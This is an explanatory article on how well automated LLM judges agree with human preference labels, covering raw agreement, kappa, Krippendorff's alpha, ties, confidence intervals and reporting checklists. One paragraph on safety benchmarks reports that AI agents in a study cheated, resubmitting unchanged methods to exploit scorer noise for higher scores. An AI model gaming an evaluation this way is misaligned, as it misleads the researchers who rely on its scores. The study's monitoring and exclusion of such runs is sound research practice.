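# Measuring how well automated evaluators agree with human preferences

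## How automated evaluators are checked against human preferences

An automated evaluator, or judge, is a program that scores a language model's answers, or picks the better of two, in place of a human reader. Most judges are themselves large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers turned to them because most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and human readers are slow and expensive. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, now relies on judges for much of its measurement. Before trusting a judge, researchers usually run it on answers that people have already compared and report the percentage of verdicts that match, often around 80%. How much this percentage shows depends on who the people were, which answers they compared and what the researchers counted as a match.

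### Preference pairs and judges

Researchers check automated evaluators against preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, and a person has either marked one answer as better or declared a tie. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, write a pair as (x, y_c, y_r), where x is the prompt, y_c the answer the person chose and y_r the one they rejected. This notation cannot represent a tie, so anyone who stores data in this form has to drop ties or break them.

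Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure behind a widely quoted claim of "over 80% agreement". They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models and paid 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare them. Labellers saw each question with two answers, without the models' names, and were asked to choose the better one by weighing qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They could also declare a tie, but were asked to do so sparingly. This produced about 3,000 votes. The same team gathered around 30,000 more in a month through Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors typed their own questions and voted between two anonymous models. The paper's data on human preference therefore came from both recruited labellers and self-selected website visitors.

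The judge, GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), received nearly the same instruction as the labellers, followed by the question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It wrote a short explanation and ended with a code for A, B or tie that a script could read. Models often favour an answer because of its position (position bias), so Zheng and colleagues ran every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only when both runs picked the same answer. Other researchers show each pair once, in random order. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) does this, using neutral names for the answers and giving the judge no hint of which one the dataset lists as chosen.

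Wei and colleagues define a judge as a model together with its prompt template, since changing the template can change the model's verdicts. The other common type of judge is the reward model. Developers train it on a large set of preference pairs to score answers so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Its verdict on a new pair is the answer with the higher score.

### Where alignment research relies on judges

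One use of automated judges is to compare methods of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on those choices, without a separate reward model. Researchers have a judge compare answers from the two resulting models and report how often each model wins. Wei and colleagues tested judges used this way on summaries and helpful dialogue, and found that their agreement with human evaluators was only mediocre.

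Automated judges also score training data. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train a health-coaching model on pairs that only a judge had scored. A human rater then ranked 80 of those pairs blind and agreed with the judge on 62, or 77.5%. The sample came from the pairs with the largest score gaps, so agreement over the whole training set may well be lower.

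Safety tests need judges because harmful behaviour tends to appear in free text that no simple rule can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, for example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it, received a score from a set of safety benchmarks and tried to raise that score. Fixed rules grade some of the benchmarks, and language-model judges grade others. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating. One recurring trick was to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope that noise in the scorer would produce a higher score. An agent can thus exploit noise that would only make a published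 comparison less precise.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the reported rate of misaligned answers shifts substantially when the judge or the cut-off changes, even though the text being scored is identical. The paper's benchmark averages the results of two judges from different model families.

### Agreement, association, reliability and validity

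Four properties of a judge are easily confused: agreement, association, reliability and validity. Agreement is the extent to which the judge's verdicts equal the human labels. Its simplest measure is raw agreement, also called accuracy or exact match, which is the share of items on which the two are equal. Association is the extent to which the judge's verdicts or scores rise and fall with the human ones, whether or not they are equal. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings reproduce one another, and validity is the extent to which ratings measure what the researchers want to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, separate reliability from validity using a distinction from the social sciences, in which random error scatters repeated measurements and reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them all in the same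 direction and reduces validity.

A judge's scores can be associated with people's scores without agreeing with them. If people give four answers the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the judge ranks the answers in the same order as people but matches none of their scores. When one label is rare, a judge can also agree with people on most items without any association between their labels. If people mark 5 of 100 chatbot replies as harmful and a judge marks 5 others, the two agree on 90 replies, even though the judge missed every reply that people had marked.

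Automated judges can also agree with one another more than people do and still match human scores poorly. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three automated judges and three human annotators scored how comprehensive an analysis was. Agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average human score. The study concludes that the judges follow a pattern they share as models. The correlations may be weak partly because the annotators agreed so little that their average is not a reliable standard.

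*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a clearer case. The researchers wanted to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working in a team, but their judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's error. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the same scoring, so the problem was the scoring criterion, and a better model would not have helped.

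High agreement with people does not guarantee that an automated evaluator is valid. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), both human and model judges are swayed towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not those answers are correct. When the same features sway both, their agreement rises while their judgements of correctness get worse.

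A judge can also be valid but unreliable, if validity means freedom from systematic error. A judge that reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random, but favours no system, position or style, is a poor guide to any single pair. Over thousands of pairs, it will still tend to place the better system ahead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) states as a general formal proposition that a judge's reliability and validity place no bound on each other. That claim does not carry over to correlations with human labels, because random error lowers them.

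### The item preference rate

People can disagree about which of two answers is better. The item preference rate is the share of the relevant human population that would prefer the first answer of a given pair. The rate may be close to 1 when the first answer is correct and the second is nonsensical, and near 0.5 when both are decent poems. A dataset with one vote per pair captures the preference of only one person from that population, so a vote for the first answer is recorded the same way whether the rate is 0.95 or 0.55.

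In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B on one question. A judge that picks A matches two of the three voters, but only one of the three pairs of voters agrees. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other by siding with the majority, without any superior insight. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar result from a check of an argument-quality judge with 288 participants. The judge matched the majority vote 72.0% of the time, while two participants matched each other only 56.0% of the time.

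Individual votes can also change. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning, and the labellers were willing to switch in 34% of cases. The rate also has no definite value until the population is specified, because doctors and patients may well prefer different answers to the same medical question.

### Two judges with the same raw agreement

Suppose people have compared 100 pairs of answers, with no ties. The researchers randomised which answer came first, and people preferred the first answer in 50 pairs. Two judges then compare the same pairs. Each judge's results fit in a 2x2 table, with the human labels in the rows and the judge's verdicts in the columns.

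| Judge One | Judge picks first | Judge picks second | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People prefer first | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People prefer second | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Judge Two | Judge picks first | Judge picks second | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People prefer first | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| People prefer second | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The matches are in the top left and bottom right cells. Judge One matches people on 40 + 40 = 80 pairs and Judge Two on 45 + 35 = 80, so both have a raw agreement of 80%. They differ in their label rates, or marginals, which measure how often a rater uses each label. People chose "first" in 50 of the 100 pairs, Judge One in 40 + 10 = 50, and Judge Two in 45 + 15 = 60. Judge One chose the first answer in 10 of its 20 errors, and Judge Two in 15 of its 20. Because people were evenly split and the order was random, this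 difference suggests that Judge Two is biased towards the first position, which the raw agreement alone does not show.

In practice, an automated evaluator's errors can run mostly in one direction. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to flag misaligned outputs and had an independent rater re-read 80 outputs. The rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more failures that it had passed, so every disagreement ran in the same direction. The sample included borderline cases, so these counts are weak evidence about ordinary outputs.

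### What a reader needs to know about "80% agreement"

When a paper states that "the judge agrees with humans 80% of the time", a reader needs several further facts before the number means much:

- Who the humans were, and how their votes became a label. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes one judge that reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert and only 0.51 with the majority of experts. By contrast, the 81.3% in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) refers to a majority of three annotators on each of 400 items.
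- How hard the pairs were. GPT-4's agreement with people in the study by Zheng and colleagues climbed from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened.
- What happened to ties, and how many pairs remained. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) annotators called 39 of 96 comparisons equally good. The reported 72% rests on the other 57, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%.
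- How often people agree with each other on the same material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, reports 86.7% between judge and annotators and 88.9% between annotators, on 90 items. The first figure would look much weaker if the annotators had agreed on nearly everything.
- The four cells of the table, or at least both label rates, together with the agreement that guessing would produce. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 recent papers and found that authors rarely state how they treated ties, invalid outputs and abstentions, any of which can change the cells.
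- Whether the human labels measure the quality that the paper is about. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, point out that a match with a reference captures only one aspect of validity. If the labellers rewarded confident prose and the paper is about factual accuracy, a judge with 80% agreement may have learned to reward confident prose.

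## What makes an agreement metric interpretable

An agreement metric is interpretable if readers can tell from its value what it implies about the judge. Raw agreement is easy to picture as 80 matches in 100 pairs, but it doesn't show whether a judge favours one position. Judge One and Judge Two above both matched people on 80 pairs, though only Judge Two leaned towards the first position. Other coefficients can be harder still to interpret, since it may be unclear what quantity a value of 0.6 represents.

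Five tests help to identify metrics that a reader can interpret:

- The metric estimates a named target quantity, which is a fact about a defined population of items and people. Statisticians call it the estimand.
- Its fixed points have a meaning. A reader should know what a judge must do to score 0 or 1 and, ideally, what the steps in between mean.
- It follows from a stated model of how verdicts arise.
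- Researchers know how its value depends on features of the dataset, such as how common each label is.
- Its value bears on a decision, such as whether the judge may replace a human rater.

Much of the thinking on what makes an agreement metric interpretable comes from content analysis, a branch of communication research in which people sort texts into categories. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) sets out five criteria for a good measure of reliability. It should work for any number of raters and treat them as interchangeable. It should depend on the categories the raters used, regardless of which ones the instructions offered. Its scale should have at least two points with a sensible interpretation. It should suit the type of data, so that a small disagreement on an ordered scale counts for less than a large one. Finally,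 researchers should be able to compute how much it varies from sample to sample. Krippendorff's earlier *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) proposed three such conditions.

### A named target quantity

In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes stability (a rater repeats their own verdicts), replicability (different raters with the same instructions reach the same verdicts) and accuracy (verdicts match a trusted standard). He recommends measuring replicability because trusted standards rarely exist.

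Papers on judges often leave open whether the human labels are a trusted standard or the opinions of some other raters. For a pair with an item preference rate of 0.55, a judge that picks the majority's preferred answer is right if the target is the majority's preference, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 55% of the time. On a dataset of such pairs, a judge that always picked the majority's answer would have a raw agreement of about 55%, and a reader who mistook the labels for a trusted standard would think it barely better than chance.

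The target also includes a population of items. Hayes and Krippendorff require the items to be independent and to approximate a random sample of the material. They also want raters who work separately and are common enough that another team could find similar ones. The health-coaching study described earlier did not meet the sampling requirement, so its 77.5% figure applies only to pairs that the judge had found clear-cut.

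### The meaning of 0, 1 and the steps between

Perfect agreement is easy to interpret in any metric, but zero is harder. Raw agreement is 0% only when two raters disagree on every item, which independent raters almost never do. For preference pairs in random order without ties, a judge that guesses will match people about half the time, so Hayes and Krippendorff go too far in concluding that all values short of 100% are unintelligible. Their objection is stronger when labels are uneven. If people mark 90% of replies as harmless, a judge that says "harmless" at random 90% of the time will agree with them on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies, so a judge with 80% agreement would be doing worse than guessing.

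Cohen's kappa sets zero at the agreement two raters would reach if their verdicts were unrelated, given how often each uses each label. Hayes and Krippendorff reject this choice too. They want zero to mean that the labels bear no relation to the items, and they object that kappa takes each rater's label frequencies as given. At the same raw agreement, raters who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than raters who use them at the same rate. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which treats raters as interchangeable.

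Krippendorff invented alpha, and the criteria fit it closely. Requiring raters to be interchangeable makes sense in content analysis, where any trained person should be able to do the coding. It suits automated judges less well, because researchers want to know whether a judge behaves differently from people, for example by choosing the first response more often.

For the steps between 0 and 1, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a formula with a direct reading:

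alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0.8 means that raters disagree one fifth as much as they would by chance. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide to coding software, instead says it means that 80% of the data is coded "to a degree better than chance". That requires an extra assumption, such as that raters always agree on 80% of the items and guess on the rest, guessing each label as often as they use it overall. Kappa is similarly hard to interpret because, according to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, it does not translate easily into the precision of a single observation.

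### A model of how verdicts arise

Wei and colleagues complain that earlier definitions of position bias and length bias (a preference for longer answers) lacked theoretical interpretability. Earlier researchers also assumed that a judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. Some measured position bias as the share of verdicts that change when the two answers swap places.

If we measure position bias by the share of verdicts that change when the two responses are swapped, we can mistake random variation for bias. Suppose a judge has no preference for either position but departs at random from its usual verdict in 10% of runs. Its verdicts before and after a swap will differ whenever exactly one of the two runs departs from the usual verdict, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. We would then report a position bias of 18% for a judge that has none.

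Wei and colleagues instead assume that the judge has an underlying verdict and some probability of flipping it, and they define bias in terms of the underlying verdict. Content analysts had drawn a related distinction for human raters. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes one measure of systematic disagreement and one of random disagreement, to be read together with alpha.

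A judge may well flip its verdict more often on close pairs than on easy ones, in which case a model that assumes one flipping probability for all pairs gives only an average. If researchers state this assumption, others can check it by running the judge several times on each kind of pair.

### Known dependence on the dataset

The same ratings can produce very different coefficients. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each portrayed the challenger, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha is 0.48 if the four rating levels are treated as unordered categories and 0.76 if they are treated as ordered, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Alpha is 0.66 if they are treated as quantities with a true zero.

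Some agreement metrics also depend on the proportion of each label in the data. Kappa generally changes with these proportions even when the judge's true and false positive rates stay the same, whereas Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, does not. A metric like kappa can still be useful if the reader knows the proportions.

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that an agreement number is interpretable only alongside the judgement scale, the treatment of ties and abstentions, the coverage (the share of items left with a verdict), the table of matches and errors, and the level of aggregation. They illustrate aggregation with a grading scheme that has two criteria, one easy (kappa 0.9) and the other rare and hard (kappa 0.2). A paper could report the judge's kappa as 0.55 by averaging the two values, or as about 0.85, by their estimate, by pooling all the decisions into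 one table.

Their audit covers 24 papers: 11 mainly on graded scores, seven on pairwise preferences, three on binary verdicts, two on panels of judges and one on several categories. Papers on graded scores tend to report several correlation coefficients, while those on pairwise preferences report agreement, accuracy or win rates. Some papers exclude ties, refusals and invalid outputs, and others count them under one of the ordinary labels.

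Rao and Callison-Burch also warn against reporting several correlation coefficients for binary verdicts, because the coefficients are then all equal. The audit contains no clear case of this, and it records that four of the seven pairwise papers reported no redundant coefficients. Fourteen of the 24 papers date from 2023, so the audit reflects the papers that established the field more than current practice.

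The paper ends with an eleven-point checklist, which asks researchers to do the following:

- Name the judgement scale before the metric. With three or more labels, state how heavily each kind of disagreement counts.
- For binary data, report raw agreement together with kappa, and at most one correlation coefficient.
- Publish the 2x2 table, or at least precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds).
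- State how ties, abstentions and invalid outputs entered the calculation, how often each occurred and how many items remained.
- Where the judge or the people used only one label, give the counts and mark the undefined coefficients as not available.
- Name the level of aggregation. For a panel of judges, choose one statistic for agreement among them and add each judge's own table.

These declarations let a reader reconstruct a number and compare it with others, but they do not improve the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their checklist assumes the human labels are reliable. That assumption is shaky for the subjective tasks on which researchers use judges most.

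### A value that bears on a decision

Hayes and Krippendorff judge agreement by whether the remaining disagreement is tolerable for the analysis that follows. They consider the common test of whether agreement is better than chance irrelevant to whether data can be trusted, because ratings can easily pass it and still be too noisy to use. In the newspaper example, they resampled the ratings 10,000 times and estimated a probability of about 1% that the true alpha is below 0.70 and about 95% that it is below 0.80. These ratings are therefore reliable enough for a researcher who needs an alpha of 0.70, but not for one who needs 0.80.

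The required level of agreement must depend on the intended use. ATLAS.ti relays Krippendorff's advice to reject data with an alpha below 0.667 and, in most cases, to rely on data at 0.800 or above, with stricter limits where a result could endanger someone's life. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, likewise tie the necessary agreement to the purposes of the study. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) question the 0.8 cut-off for computational linguistics, where researchers use labelled data completely differently from the content analysts of the 1970s, who wanted to correlate two variables. Training a reward model on preference pairs is also very different from correlating two variables.

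*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, matches its metrics to the decisions they inform. Its purpose is to rank systems, so it includes a rank correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. The pass mark is central to German grading, so it also reports kappa for pass or fail. It adds the average size of the judge's deviations from the human grades because a correlation would miss uniform strictness. It uses a separate statistical test designed to assess whether the judge can replace a human reviewer.

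### The Landis and Koch bands

Many papers interpret kappa without reference to any decision, by looking up an adjective. The usual source is Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. The University of York page prints their labels beside a version that Altman adapted in 1991:

| Landis and Koch's label | Range of kappa | Altman's label |
|---|---|---|
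| Almost perfect | above 0.80 | Very good |
| Substantial | above 0.60, up to 0.80 | Good |
| Moderate | above 0.40, up to 0.60 | Moderate |
| Fair | above 0.20, up to 0.40 | Fair |
| Slight | from 0 up to 0.20 | Poor |
| Poor | negative | no label |

Landis and Koch presented general statistical methods for studying disagreement between raters. They introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent and gave no derivation for the boundaries. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing one example.

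In that example, two neurologists sorted the same patient records into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or absent multiple sclerosis. For 149 patients from Winnipeg, they chose the same class 43% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21 ("fair"). Landis and Koch then relaxed the definition of a match. Treating "certain" and "probable" as one class raised kappa to 0.33, and also merging "possible" with "doubtful" raised it to 0.41 ("moderate"). When any two neighbouring classes counted as a match, kappa reached 0.60. For the 69 patients from New Orleans, the same steps raised kappa from 0.30 ("fair") to 0.79 ("substantial"), though the diagnoses had not changed.

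The boundaries matter for ordinary judge studies too. Judge One, with 80 matches in 100 evenly split pairs, has a kappa of 0.60, which is "moderate". One more match would raise it to 0.62, which is "substantial". Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, based on the sampling variance that Rao and Callison-Burch give for a table with exactly these proportions, and so covers most of both bands.

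Recent papers still rely on the scale or on similar rules of thumb. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of legal arguments labelled by a language model, reprints the scale with an arrow marking its own kappa of 0.85 as "almost perfect". *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) describes a kappa of 0.44 on 70 summaries as moderate agreement, and *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses the scale's bands to check a model's labels on 96 papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and those above 0.8 strong, without citing a source. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) is more careful, noting that such readings vary between fields and describing agreement as an indicator that depends on context.

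*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest by including the bands in its formal definition of kappa. It tested 54 language models as judges of whether an answer matched a reference, and compared them with three human annotators, who agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801. One Mixtral model scored 0.813 and one Llama model 0.798. The bands rate the Mixtral model "almost perfect" but the Llama model and the human annotators "substantial". The human baseline is far more informative here because it shows that both models score very close to the level of agreement between people.

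### When a rough convention is good enough

*Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a textbook chapter, reports that researchers with long experience of kappa find the Landis and Koch bands useful. It accepts both those bands and Altman's, but objects that people apply them without regard to sampling error. A coefficient of 0.50 counts as "moderate" however small the study, but with ten items, two raters and two categories it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The chapter recommends estimating the probability that the true value falls in each band, then using the highest label that the true value reaches with more than 95% probability. Under this rule, Judge One would remain "moderate", and so would a judge with one more match.

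A rough convention is also defensible for someone who only wants to choose among several judges. It then hardly matters whether a kappa of 0.6 is good in absolute terms, as long as every judge is tested on the same items, with the same label coding and the same human labels. Item difficulty, the mix of human labels and the annotators' mistakes are then the same for all the judges, so a clearly higher kappa reflects something about the judge. If people also split evenly between two labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so both metrics rank the judges identically. Han and colleagues meet the basic conditions, because all their judges scored the same 1,994 answers. The ranking still comes from the kappa values, since the convention's adjectives hide differences within a band and exaggerate small differences at its edge.

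Agreement scores are harder to compare across studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* collects kappas from ten studies, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78, and describes them as broadly "moderate" to "strong". The studies use different tasks and rating scales, so the judge with a kappa of 0.59 may have done better work, on harder material, than the judge with 0.88.

A single label can also mislead within one study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) tested automated judges on chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.74, labeled "substantial" in the study, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. A developer who relied on the overall label could trust the judges even on the criterion where they agree least with humans.

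Agreement among people on the same items is a better benchmark than a fixed scale. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with the combined labels of five experts at a kappa of 0.77 when rating memorisation and 0.82 when rating validity. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at 0.62 to 0.88 on memorisation and 0.82 to 0.91 on validity. The judge was therefore near the middle of the human range on memorisation and at the bottom of it on validity, although the fixed bands would rate its validity agreement higher. Even this comparison probably favours the judge, because the combined labels of five experts are usually less noisy than the labels of one expert, which each expert was compared with.

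## Raw agreement, ties and abstentions

Raw agreement estimates the probability that a judge and an annotator give the same verdict on a random item from the dataset. Zheng and colleagues also treat the annotator as random, so their figure is the probability that GPT-4 agrees with a random person on a random question. Agreement rates are common in the 134 studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews. But an agreement rate applies only to items like those in the dataset, and it can change by 20 points depending on how researchers count ties.

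### Easy pairs and close pairs

Suppose a judge matches annotators on 95% of easy pairs, where one answer is plainly better, and on 60% of close pairs. Its raw agreement is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind in the dataset.

| Dataset | Easy pairs | Close pairs | Raw agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mostly easy | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5% |
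| Mostly close | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5% |

Both rows show the same judge. A better judge, with 97% agreement on easy pairs and 65% on close ones, would score 74.6% on the mostly close dataset. In a comparison across papers, it would look ten points worse than the weaker judge did on the mostly easy dataset.

Zheng and colleagues compared models ranging from LLaMA-13B, which often gave poor answers, to GPT-4, and agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between two models widened. Anyone who uses a judge to choose between two similar versions of one model should expect agreement nearer 70%. If researchers report agreement separately for easy and close pairs, readers can reweight it for their own use. For a use in which 90% of pairs are close, the judge in the table would have an agreement of 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 60% = 63.5%. Researchers should measure difficulty without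 using the judge, for example by the share of annotators who chose the same answer.

### Sampling error and repeated prompts

A second dataset of the same size and kind would give a slightly different raw agreement. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the raw agreement and n is the number of pairs, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs. For 80% agreement on 500 pairs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, so the interval is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for 100 pairs.

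Datasets often contain several pairs for each prompt, and a judge that misinterprets a prompt will probably get more than one of them wrong. Suppose the 500 pairs consist of five pairs for each of 100 prompts, and the judge's successes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and the interval widens from ±3.5 to ±5.2 percentage points. If the judge always got all five pairs for a prompt right or all five wrong, the 500 pairs would provide no more information than 100 independent pairs.

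A cluster bootstrap accounts for this without estimating the correlation. Researchers draw 100 prompts with replacement from the 100 in the dataset, include all five of a prompt's pairs each time it is drawn, and compute the raw agreement. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend the same approach for judges that grade each answer on several criteria, because one misreading can cause errors in several grades.

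The judgements in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are heavily clustered. People compared two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed in where an advertisement appeared. Each of 258 conversations had four possible positions, which make six pairs. Annotators answered six questions about each pair, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without, giving 72 judgements per conversation and 18,576 in total. The paper gives 95% intervals of about ±1.6 points for its automated judges. The simple formula gives the same width for the 3,714 rows in the test set with labelled advertisements, so the intervals probably treat judgements about the same conversation as independent. If so, they are too narrow.

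Clustering matters even more in small studies. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers in their own fields. The experts agreed with a language-model judge 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, but each field had only 25 prompts. Adding experts per prompt gives a better estimate of expert opinion on those 25 prompts, but little information about how the judge would do on others. In the worst case, where either all or none of the votes on each prompt match the judge, the interval around the 68% extends about 18 points either side. The study therefore can't show that the judge agreed with experts more in dietetics than in mental health.

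### Two judges on the same pairs

When two judges have assessed the same pairs, overlapping confidence intervals do not settle whether one is better. Pairs that both judges get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between them. Suppose Judge Three matches annotators on 400 of 500 pairs (80%) and Judge Four on 415 (83%). These totals can arise in very different ways:

| Pairs on which | Similar judges | Dissimilar judges |
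|---|---:|---:|
| both judges match the annotator | 388 | 340 |
| only Judge Three matches | 12 | 60 |
| only Judge Four matches | 27 | 75 |
| neither matches | 73 | 25 |

McNemar's test uses only the two middle rows. If the judges were equally good, each would win about half of the pairs on which just one of them matches. In the version that Ai and colleagues use, the test statistic is

(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

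where a and b are the counts in the two middle rows. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The similar judges give 14²/39 = 5.0, and the dissimilar ones 14²/135 = 1.5. Judge Four's lead of three points is therefore statistically significant in the first case and could easily be luck in the second.

Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of their human comparisons. On the remaining comparisons with labelled advertisements, it agreed with annotators 50.5% of the time. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of eight larger models without this training, agreed 48.1% of the time. The two confidence intervals overlap, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.009. This test also assumes independent items, so a safer analysis would resample whole conversations and recompute the difference between the two judges each time.

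### Errors in opposite directions

Raw agreement counts errors in both directions the same way, which is why Judge One and the biased Judge Two both had 80% agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that Cohen's kappa and the usual correlation coefficients have the same limitation, because swapping the two error counts doesn't change them either.

The direction of errors matters a great deal when a judge grades answers as correct or incorrect and researchers report the share that it accepts. Suppose people accept 70 of 100 answers and the judge agrees with them on 90. If the judge's ten errors are all wrong acceptances, it gives the model a score of 80%. If they are all wrong rejections, the score is 60%, and with five of each it is 70%, exactly the human score. In general, if the judge alone accepts a share u of the answers and people alone accept a share v:

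raw agreement = 1 − (u + v)

judge's score − human score = u − v

The gap between the two scores can therefore be anything from zero up to the full rate of disagreement.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) measured such gaps by having 11 language models and two simple text-matching rules grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about it. In a check on 1,200 answers, three annotators matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Most judges had high raw agreement, but in some cases their scores differed from the human scores by 10 to 20 points. Even the scores from the three best judges, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, were up to five points off.

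The paper also states that judges with over 90% agreement can give scores that are more than 10 points off. This is impossible on a single set of answers, since a 10-point gap requires disagreement on at least 10% of them, but it can happen if the agreement is averaged over several models. A judge might match people on 95% of the answers from eight models and 80% from a ninth, which averages to 93%, and still misstate the ninth model's score by 20 points. One small judge, Gemma 2B, scored some models too high and others too low.

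A bias that affects every model equally does less harm if researchers only want a ranking. One of the text-matching rules, which accepted any response containing a reference answer, agreed with people much less closely than the best judges did, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The models differed widely in ability, though, so they were fairly easy to rank. All of these judges are now obsolete, but the arithmetic that links errors to scores applies to any judge.

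### Two ways of counting ties

When people and judges can call a pair a tie, researchers must decide what counts as a match. Zheng and colleagues report results under two conventions. One keeps ties as a third verdict, so a tie matches only another tie. The other drops every comparison in which either side called a tie. The table gives agreement on their 80 two-turn questions, with the number of votes in brackets.

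| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people, first turn | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 66% (1,325) | 85% (864) |
| Two people, second turn | 67% (707) | 82% (474) |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The well-known claim of "over 80% agreement" comes from the right-hand column, which shows how often GPT-4 and a person pick the same side when both pick one. The left-hand column shows how often their verdicts match when a tie counts as a third possible verdict. In the first turn, GPT-4 agrees with humans slightly more often than humans agree with each other under both conventions, but in the second turn its agreement is a point lower than theirs when ties count.

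None of these leads is secure. The difference between 85% and 81% has a margin of error of about four points even if all the votes are independent, and the votes come from only 80 questions.

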